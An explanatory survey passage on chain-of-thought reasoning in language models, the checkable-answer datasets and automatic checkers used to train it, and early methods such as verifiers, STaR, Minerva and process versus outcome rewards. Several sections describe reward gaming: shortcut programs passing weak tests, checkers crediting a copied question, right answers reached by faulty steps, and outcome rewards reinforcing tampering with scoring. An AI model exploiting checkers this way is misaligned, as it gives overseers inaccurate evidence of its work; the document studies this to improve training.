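Here are five invented chains for the cafeteria problem, which starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6:

| Chain | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 + 6 = 26, then 23 − 26 = −3 | −3 |
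| 3 | 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 23 − 20 = 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 − 6 = 14 fewer apples, then 23 − 14 = 9 | 9 |

The answer 9 gets three votes, and −3 and 3 get one each, so the method returns 9. The three correct chains reach the same answer by different routes, while the two mistaken chains disagree. Wang and colleagues assume that this is typical, in which case the right answer doesn't need a majority to win. If a model is right in 40% of its chains and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, forty chains should give about sixteen votes for the right answer and at most about four for any other. The method returns a wrong answer when one mistake is more common than the correct solution, for example if most chains forget the six apples bought.

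Voting over forty chains per question raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, a Codex model's from 60.1% to 78.0%, and the small UL2 model's from 4.1% to 7.3%. The PaLM and Codex scores were well above the 55% that fine-tuned GPT-3 reached with its verifier. Voting required no training, but each answer took forty times as much computation.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probability. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the length-adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for every chain. They concluded that the model could not reliably distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Voting does not require the model to make this distinction, because it relies on correct answers agreeing with each other. It works only where answers have a fixed form that a program can compare.

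### Why writing steps helps

In a single pass, each layer of a transformer can build on the one before, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence. It can do many operations in parallel, but this doesn't help when each one needs the result of the previous one.

Written steps get around the limit because each new pass can start from the results of earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without steps, the network's depth bounds the number of serial computations, and that *T* steps raise the bound to *T*. This may also explain why dots didn't help LaMDA. They give the model more passes, but every dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so a dot can't carry a result from one pass to the next.

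Theorists describe the limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if each gate may check whether enough of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Researchers widely believe that TC⁰ does not include finding where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles. A transformer can solve this problem by writing down the positions after every shuffle, as a person would.

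The gain depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length *n*. The second and third rows below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The fourth row gives a result summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

| Number of steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing known to lie outside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, a class fairly close to TC⁰ that needs very little memory |
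| About *n* | Any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs usually have the transformer simulate a simple computer. Each token it writes records part of the computer's memory, and the model reads these tokens to carry out the next operation.

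These results show what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which a real model may never learn. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* states this caveat and suggests studying whether fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, helps models use the power that steps give them. A transformer can also gain this power without writing out steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly, like the Universal Transformer of 2018, can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of rounds. Written steps had the practical advantage of working on models that companies had already built.

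Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) offer another explanation, based on learning, in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They consider a model that has seen each kind of step in training but never the whole problem. Their example is a model that can translate English into French and French into German, and so can translate English into German by writing the French in between. They prove that the expected error on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the single steps. The constant does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum can still grow with every step.

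This may explain why small models got worse. If errors are independent and any error ruins the answer, a model that gets 98% of its steps right completes a five-step chain correctly about 90% of the time, while one that gets 80% right does so only 33% of the time. Past some level of reliability, a modest improvement in single steps therefore produces a large improvement in final answers, which may partly explain the apparent threshold in size.

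### How the finding has held up

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between prompts with and without steps from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. Steps added 14.2 points on average for symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, the average went from 56.1% to 56.8%. They then ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 sets of questions, with these averages:

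| Kind of question | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Loosely defined reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Even on knowledge questions, part of the gain came from maths. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Writing out steps helped mostly with carrying out calculations and less with planning them. Results were usually better still when the model wrote its plan as a program and a computer ran it. Comparing step-by-step answers with direct ones also slightly overstates the benefit of the steps, because they use more computation. A fair test would let the direct method use as much, for instance by combining answers to several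 prompts.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason, cites experiments in which step-by-step reasoning made models do substantially worse on puzzles where deliberating also makes people do worse. It also cites a study of planning how to stack blocks, in which the benefit of step-by-step reasoning faded quickly once the problems became more complex than the examples in the prompt.

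The size threshold for chain-of-thought prompting has held up worst of the 2022 findings. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, writing out steps raised the maths score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 16.0% to 47.8%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 from 15.9% to 53.5%. It would have lowered the score of a 2022 model of that size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the falling threshold to better methods and to fine-tuning models for chains of thought. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the test questions; Sprague and colleagues did not check for this.

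The prompt has come to matter less. Sprague and colleagues found that worked examples did about as well as an instruction alone, and that four popular wordings gave similar results on Llama 3.1. By then, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems, so for comparison the researchers had to tell models to answer immediately. The 27.6-point gain on maths therefore measures the value of the steps, and is a poor guide to how much a user gains by asking for them.

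Reasoning models go further and write a long chain of thought without being asked. None of the 14 models in the study was a reasoning model, and o1-preview came out in the same month as the paper. If asking for steps added little to models that wrote them by default, it should add even less to models trained to write them at length, but that is an extrapolation from the study's results.

### A latent ability

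Kojima and colleagues also found large gains on the original GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Much of the ability was therefore there before researchers used the right prompts and measured the results. This supports the users who had reported such prompts in 2020, although it doesn't show that their particular prompts worked. Wei and colleagues similarly concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. They left open whether the network is really reasoning.

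The demonstration dates from January 2022, but the headline figure of 56.9% may be later. It appears in a revised text that cites leaderboards from May, and Google's paper on PaLM came out in April. Whichever date is right, one to five months passed between the scratchpad paper's statement of the idea and a result that convinced outsiders.

In 2022 nobody had a dependable way to strengthen a model's ability to reason step by step. Researchers could use a larger model, write a better prompt or take a vote over more chains, but none of these taught a given model to reason better. Fine-tuning on written chains was possible, but Wei and colleagues warned that paying people to write enough of them could be prohibitively expensive, and suggested that model-written chains might avoid the cost. Some of those chains would be wrong, and the model's own probabilities did not help identify them. Training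 on model-written chains therefore required a large supply of problems whose answers a program could check.

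## Problems with checkable answers: the data that training needed

A program can mark a model's attempts only if the answer is checkable, and not every checkable problem is useful for training. If a model gets all its attempts at a problem right, or all of them wrong, the scores give no reason to prefer one attempt to another. The useful problems are the ones it solves some of the time, and these change as it improves. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on its own reasoning model, describes removing every problem that an existing model answered correctly in all of several attempts. Having too few problems is also a drawback, because a model that repeatedly sees the same few hundred questions can memorize the answers instead of learning how to find them.

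### The main sets, 2017 to 2022

Exams and contests were the obvious source of checkable problems, because examiners also want answers they can mark quickly. Six collections matter most for the years before o1.

| Set | Date | Training problems | Test problems | Source | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | May 2017 | 100,949 | 250 | Admission-test questions, and imitations by paid workers | One of five options |
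| MATH | March 2021 | 7,500 | 5,000 | High school maths competitions | Number or expression |
| APPS | May 2021 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Coding websites | Program |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | none | 164 | Written by hand at OpenAI | Program |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 7,473 | 1,319 | Written by paid workers | Whole number |
| CodeContests | March 2022 | 13,328 | 165 | Programming contests | Program |

Ling and colleagues built the AQuA dataset for their work on written rationales. They started from 34,202 questions of the kind found in the GMAT and GRE, two admission tests for graduate study. Then they paid online workers to write new questions, each similar to one of five they were shown. This added 70,318 questions, but some workers only changed the numbers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, criticise AQuA for its repeated templates and poor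 quality control, and say that even a cleaned-up subset has inconsistencies in around 30% of its data.

Cobbe and colleagues built their own set, GSM8K, in response to this. Workers wrote every problem, and the team estimates that fewer than 2% contain errors that make them unusable. The team chose a difficulty of two to eight steps of school arithmetic, which was hard but not hopeless for the largest models of 2021.

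In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) report that the models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. On a sample of twenty problems, a computer science PhD student who dislikes maths got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Extrapolating from their models' scores, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. Writing out a solution before answering lowered the models' scores on MATH. On GSM8K, an easier dataset published seven months later, a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% without them, which made GSM8K the better dataset for testing whether steps help.

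For code, *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collected problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, along with 131,777 test cases. The best model tested solved about 1% of the problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, written to measure OpenAI's Codex. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, and the CodeContests dataset that came with it.

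HumanEval was purely a test, and its 164 problems were too few for much else. MATH, GSM8K and APPS were also created mainly as benchmarks, but each included a training set with worked solutions for models to imitate. Reinforcement learning can use these training sets without the worked solutions, because it needs only the questions and either final answers or tests.

### Marking a maths answer

The checker for MATH shows the usual procedure:

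1. **Extract.** Every reference solution puts its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and models that train on the set learn to do the same. The checker reads what is inside the box and ignores the working.
2. **Normalise.** It drops spaces, allows units to be present or absent, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and accepts the factors of a product in any order.
3. **Compare.** It tests whether the result matches the reference answer exactly. Some other checkers compare symbolically. An algebra program subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies, and counts the two as equal if nothing is left.
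4. **Return a score.** The score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that their rules cover nearly every way in which two answers can be equivalent. But the rules also fix a format for the reference answers, with polynomials in order of decreasing degree and no multiplication sign between a number and a variable. A model that ignores this format can lose the mark for a right answer. Suppose the problem is to expand (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3), and the reference answer is *x*² + 5*x* + 6. These are five invented answers:

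| Answer in the box | Exact match | Symbolic comparison | Score it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² + 5*x* + 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 5*x* + *x*² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*² + 5 × *x* + 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*² + 6*x* + 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact matching marks two correct answers wrong. Symbolic comparison accepts both, but it also gives full marks to the fourth answer, which only copies the question. The second mistake is probably worse for training, because a false 1 rewards the model for not solving the problem. If the model already uses the expected format some of the time, a false 0 mostly teaches it to use that format more often.

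Whole-number answers avoid most of this. On GSM8K, simply comparing the two strings is enough. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes DAPO-Math-17k, a set of competition questions rewritten so that every answer is an integer. ByteDance's researchers rewrote some of their questions in the same way.

### Marking a program

Two correct programs can look completely different, so comparing a program with a reference solution is a poor test. The checker runs it instead:

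1. It takes the code out of the model's response.
2. It starts the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the code should not be able to get out of.
3. It feeds the code a series of inputs, usually with a limit on time and memory, and compares each output with the expected one. Most of these tests are hidden, meaning that they don't appear in the problem statement.
4. It returns 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise.

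The sandbox is needed because nobody has read the code before it runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues designed theirs to stop a program from altering the machine, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out, and they blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

Some checkers give more than two scores. *CodeRL* (2022), an early project that trained a code model by reinforcement learning, gave −1 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails at least one test and +1 to one that passes them all.

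"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" includes a contest problem called Backspace that shows how a wrong program can pass the published examples. Someone types a string one character at a time and can replace any keystroke with Backspace, which deletes the last remaining character. The program must print YES if the typist can produce a given target string, and NO otherwise. A correct solution works backwards from the ends of the two strings. An invented shortcut instead prints YES only when the original string ends with the target. The first four rows below are the published examples, and the last is an invented hidden test.

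| Typed string | Target | Correct output | Output of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES | YES |
| abc | a | YES | NO |

The shortcut gets all four published examples right. It fails on the last row, where the typist can type *a* and *b* and then press Backspace instead of *c*, leaving *a*. A checker that used only the published examples would score the shortcut the same as a real solution, and training would make such shortcuts more common.

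### How often wrong answers pass

AlphaCode's developers measured how common such false passes were. For each set, they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Set | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12 | 62% |
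| CodeContests | 204 | 4% |

They cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%, mainly by generating new tests. They altered existing inputs at random, ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same expected output, because a program that always prints that output would pass. But they applied this filter only to the evaluation problems, which also have more than twice as many generated tests as the training problems, so the 4% is probably too low for the training problems. The tests also miss many slow programs. In the final version, 46% of passing programs were either wrong or too slow for the contest's limits.

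Hendrycks and colleagues had looked at the same weakness in APPS and reported a lower figure, under 1%. They checked the problems with only two tests, where their model had passed 12, and found that 8 of the 12 programs were wrong. They then divided 8 by the roughly 886 problems of that kind. That calculation is right for a benchmark, because it measures how much false passes inflate the score. But in training, the model learns from the programs that pass, and two thirds of those were wrong. If a problem has two tests with YES or NO answers, a program that guesses will pass one time in four. More tests help, and according to *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024), a later version of HumanEval has 80 times as many.

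Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, starting from a few worked examples and keeping only attempts with the right final answer. Human raters then found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the trained model's solutions that had the right final answer. The raters often disagreed, and the figure is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

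Answers can also leak. If the base model's training text included the answer to a question, the model can earn the reward by recalling it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason, after noting that more than ten public code repositories already held solutions to problems from Codeforces, one of the sources of APPS. CodeContests instead splits its problems by date. All its training data was public by 14 July 2021, its validation problems come from the following two months, and its test problems are later still. This protects the test, but a newer base model may still have trained on the training problems and their solutions. By April 2025 the absence of leaked problems had become a selling point, and the full title of *DeepMath-103K* (2025), another maths collection, includes the word "decontaminated".

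### Larger collections, and fields without short answers

*DeepSeek-R1* lists 88,000 problems used for R1's reasoning training: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 in bug-fixing, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Public collections grew quickly in the months after R1's release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists OpenR1-Math-220k, with about 220,000 maths problems; KodCode, which consists entirely of synthetic coding problems; and II-Thought, with 342,000 problems in maths, science, code and riddles.

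These totals overstate what is usable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a set of 274,000 science problems extracted automatically from other texts. The researchers removed those without a retrievable solution, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether R1's answer agreed with the reference, and kept only the problems where it did. This left 25,000, or about 9%. The filter also removed sound problems that R1 got wrong, and a stronger model might learn most from these. ByteDance's researchers found wrong reference answers in their data too, and had experts check the suspect problems by hand. Their final set had 100,000 problems.

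Developers have expanded training beyond maths and code mostly by choosing or rewriting questions to suit the checkers. All of R1's 22,000 science questions are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark but gives a blind guess a fair chance of reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) lists newer tasks, such as answering questions about tables or predicting what a program will print, and mentions a library of more than a hundred generators that produce puzzles and the means to check them. A generator can make fresh puzzles indefinitely, which solves the problems of both supply and leaks, but only for subjects that can be turned into puzzles.

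Problems whose answers are hard to check automatically tend to be left out. One collection in the survey excluded questions with several parts, questions that refer to a figure, and requests for a proof. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but someone must first translate the problem into that language. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented MATH partly as a way to avoid this step. ByteDance's researchers kept a separate training set for questions with no definite answer. They state that their model's reasoning ability comes mainly from the checkable problems and can carry over to the others. If that is right, automatic checking doesn't have to work in every field. However, this is a company's description of its own model, and a skill that transfers from algebra to chemistry may not transfer to legal advice.

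### Whether data held the idea up

If a lack of suitable problems delayed reinforcement learning on language models, that training should have started soon after the problem sets appeared, as it did for three of them.

| Set | Appeared | Early use in reinforcement learning on a language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | May 2021 | July 2022, *CodeRL* | 14 months |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 2022, no later than November (Uesato and colleagues) | 13 months at most |
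| CodeContests | March 2022 | March 2022, AlphaCode | None |
| MATH | March 2021 | June 2024 or earlier | 39 months at most |

AlphaCode is a weak case because its model learned from programs that people had submitted to contests, not from its own scored attempts. Uesato and colleagues credit Zelikman and colleagues, who published earlier in 2022, with the method of keeping attempts that reach the right final answer, so the gap for GSM8K is probably shorter than 13 months. The MATH date comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), which reports reinforcement learning on MATH's training problems but does not claim to be the first to do so. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues were still using MATH only to test whether skill on GSM8K carried over to other problems.

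APPS was still in use when *RLTF* (2023) compared three ways of training on it with feedback from tests. *CodeRL* also cites work from 2017 and 2018 that used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, but only in small special-purpose languages.

AQuA complicates the claim that data was the bottleneck. It had 100,000 checkable problems in 2017, more than R1 used eight years later, but reasoning models did not follow, partly because the problems were of poor quality and partly because the models of 2017 were weak. Standard networks did no better on AQuA than guessing, and Ling and colleagues' own model got little more than a third of the test questions right. Three better datasets, MATH, APPS and GSM8K, appeared between March and October 2021, just before Nye and colleagues suggested rewarding a model for correct answers reached through a scratchpad. A shortage of good problems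 plausibly helped to delay the idea until then.

The shortage of checkable problems explains much less of the time after 2021. By March 2022 the four sets in the table contained about 33,000 training problems, with some overlap between the two code sets. Researchers began training on them that year, with poor results. The model in *CodeRL* solved a little over 2% of APPS problems on the first attempt, and a 6-billion-parameter model trained with Zelikman and colleagues' method solved about 11% of GSM8K. It is unclear whether more problems of the same kind would have helped much when models solved so few.

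The 33,000 problems are well short of R1's 88,000, which also covered more subjects. That is the best argument on the other side, but nobody has shown that R1 needed them all, and "100 Days After DeepSeek-R1" describes a method that trains on a small number of especially useful problems. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so we can't make the same comparison for the first product. Many of the largest public collections also came after R1 and depend on it. R1 wrote the solutions and tests for KodCode, and its answers determined which science problems *Scaling Up RL* kept. Those collections made reasoning models easier to copy, but the first ones can't have needed them.

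GSM8K was just under three years old when OpenAI released o1-preview. The datasets behind Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs were about that old on average, and he blamed the delay in those cases on a lack of data. But researchers were training on GSM8K within about a year of its release, so something else must explain most of the gap before o1-preview.

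## First attempts to train the skill, 2021 to early 2024

Researchers first trained models on GSM8K in the paper that introduced it. By early 2024 they had tried most parts of the recipe that DeepSeek later published for R1. They disagreed about how to judge the written steps. A program can check the final answer, people can read every step, or a second model can learn to do either.

### A second model as judge

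Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Extrapolating from the scores at different sizes, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of the problems this way. They attributed the difficulty partly to the fact that a single mistake usually ruins a solution, and the models of 2021 had no way to go back and correct it.

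Their alternative left the slips alone and tried to pick out the solutions without any:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, for two passes over the human solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a separate model, the verifier, on these roughly 750,000 marked solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
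4. For a new problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

The generator gets only two passes because more training makes its 100 attempts too alike, so that they include a right one less often.

With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. The verifier also raised the larger model's score from about a third of the problems to 55%. It didn't help on small training sets, probably because it memorised the right answers.

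Two other results suggest that the verifier's judgement was shallow. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier relied on rough cues. The score also rose as the number of candidate solutions increased to about 400 per problem, then fell. More candidates make it likelier that the verifier will rate a wrong solution highly.

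A verifier also doesn't improve the generator. If none of the 100 solutions is right, the verifier can't select a correct one. Every new question requires another 100 solutions.

### Learning from correct attempts

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained the model that writes the solutions. It appeared in March 2022, three months after the scratchpad paper suggested rewarding models for right answers. It names Expert Iteration, the method from the 2017 paper on Hex, as an inspiration, so the game-playing work did influence the training of reasoning.

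STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated these steps:

1. Put a few worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer for every training problem.
2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have it write a new chain. If this chain ends in the right answer, keep it but delete the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
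4. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept, and use the result in the next round.

Without the hints, the model learns only from problems it can already solve, and the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones.

Here is an invented round with five problems.

| Problem | Right answer | First attempt | Attempt with the hint | Chain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 apples, use 20, buy 6 | 9 | 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | Not needed | First |
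| Half of 30 pupils walk to school, and 3 of those are ill | 12 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15, 15 − 3 = 12 | Not needed | First |
| 4 boxes of 6 eggs, 5 eggs break | 19 | 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19 | Hinted |
| Two $20 shirts at 25% off | 30 | 2 × 20 = 40, 40 − 25 = 15 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Hinted |
| Distance after 2 hours at 60 km/h and 1 hour at 30 km/h | 150 | 60 + 30 = 90 | 2 × 60 = 120, 120 − 30 = 90 | None |

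The model solves two of the five problems unaided, and the hints add two more chains, so it trains on four. Suppose the egg chain teaches it to multiply before adding, and in the next round it also solves the eggs and the journey. It now solves four of the five, and the journey supplies a chain for the first time. The shirt chain is nonsense, but it passes the filter because its last number is right. It teaches the model to look for numbers that add up to an answer it won't have in a test. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early experiments hints produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

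Keeping only the right attempts is an approximate form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To raise the expected reward, training moves the parameters in the direction

Σᵢ E[1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

where *x*ᵢ is a problem, *y*ᵢ its right answer, and *r*ᵢ and *ŷ*ᵢ the chain and answer that the model writes. E is the average over the model's possible attempts, and ∇ log *p* is the direction that makes an attempt more probable. The factor 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) is zero for wrong answers, so those attempts drop out, just as they do in step 2. STaR takes two shortcuts. It uses only the single chain that the model finds most probable, and it makes many updates before having the model write new ones.

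| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model thirty times its size that had been fine-tuned to give answers directly. In addition, it started below 1% on two-digit sums and after sixteen rounds reached 89.5% on sums with up to five digits. It did much worse on GSM8K, where the trained model still got nine problems in ten wrong. It had produced a chain it could learn from for fewer than 30% of the training problems.

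Zelikman and colleagues say the method's main requirement is that the starting model does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition. Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem, because chains that reach the right answer by luck also pass the filter.

### More mathematical text

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, improved the starting model instead. In June 2022 they built Minerva by continuing the ordinary next-token training of Google's PaLM models on a further 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas intact when they cleaned the web pages. The training did not use marked answers or rewards.

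| Parameters (billions) | MATH before | MATH after | MATH after, with voting | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | GSM8K after, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| 62 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| 540 | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

Fifteen months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion parameters, using better training text and a vote over 256 chains per problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had seen the questions before. They searched the training web pages for 100 problems on which the model's votes agreed most and found none of them. Changing the wording or numbers in twenty problems didn't systematically lower its accuracy either.

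The 62-billion-parameter model reached the right answer at least once in 256 tries on 84.5% of MATH problems. Some of those answers were lucky, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that the figure would still be above 68% without them. Voting among the model's answers picked the right one on only 43.4% of problems. The model could therefore write correct solutions to many problems but couldn't reliably produce them or pick them out. Rewarding right answers should help in that situation. Fine-tuning Minerva on MATH's human-written solutions brought no improvement.

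### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two ways of scoring a solution. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on each step. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, starting with either five worked examples in the prompt or a model already fine-tuned on the human solutions.

Their simplest method is STaR without the hints. In each of five rounds, the model writes 96 solutions to each problem, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest.

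They also trained two kinds of reward model, their name for a verifier that can supply rewards. An outcome reward model learns from final answers, as in the work of Cobbe and colleagues. A process reward model learns from labelled steps, and people produced 9,856 of these by marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. When trained with the outcome reward model, the language model learns from whichever complete solution scores highest. When trained with the process reward model, it writes 96 candidates for the next step, continues from the one that scores highest, and repeats this until it reaches an answer.

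The table gives the share of test problems with the right final answer.

| Training | One answer | Vote over 96 | Vote weighted by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 45.7% | 58.6% | 72.2% |
| Five examples, then right final answers | 63.6% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Five examples, then outcome reward model | 68.5% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Human solutions | 58.9% | 77.7% | 85.9% |
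| Human solutions, then right final answers | 65.0% | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | 68.8% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | 65.6% | 82.4% | 87.1% |

Learning from right final answers added 18 points to the single-answer score of a model that had seen only five worked solutions. It then scored higher than a model fine-tuned on thousands of them, but the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead when each model's answer was chosen by a vote among its samples. Final answers also take far less labeling effort, at one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. The core of R1's training is the same method, at a larger scale and on much harder problems. The scores may be slightly too high, because Uesato and colleagues chose the best of the five training rounds by its error on the test set.

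The main argument against this kind of training was that a model could reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The trained model correctly calculated 6 a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. Among its solutions with right answers, 19.8% contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions.

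Training with rewards from the outcome reward model improved both the answers and the reasoning. When the reward model also helped choose the final answer, the share of right answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The outcome reward model had learned only from final-answer labels, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with human labels of the steps 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

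They also had safety reasons to prefer process rewards. An outcome reward reinforces any route to a good score, including one that people can't follow or one that tampers with the scoring. A process reward reinforces only steps that a person approves, but it requires people who understand the work. Their rule of thumb was to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete check exists, and to reward steps elsewhere.

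The comparison with STaR shows how much the starting model mattered. GPT-J ended at 10.7% on GSM8K and DeepMind's model at 63.6%, a gap of 53 points, of which 43 already existed before either model was trained on its own answers.

### Human labels for every step

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between the two kinds of reward. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using GPT-4, the harder MATH problems and about eighty times as many step labels.

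1. They had GPT-4 write solutions with one step per line, kept the ones with right answers, and fine-tuned it on those. This is one round of STaR without hints, but here its only purpose was to teach the format.
2. Paid workers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, since those had the most to teach it.
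3. The process reward model learned to predict the labels from 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.
4. For each test problem, the reward model scored a large number of GPT-4's solutions, up to 1,860, and returned the best.

A solution's score is the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the steps' probabilities. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, while two at 0.99 and one at 0.3 give 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

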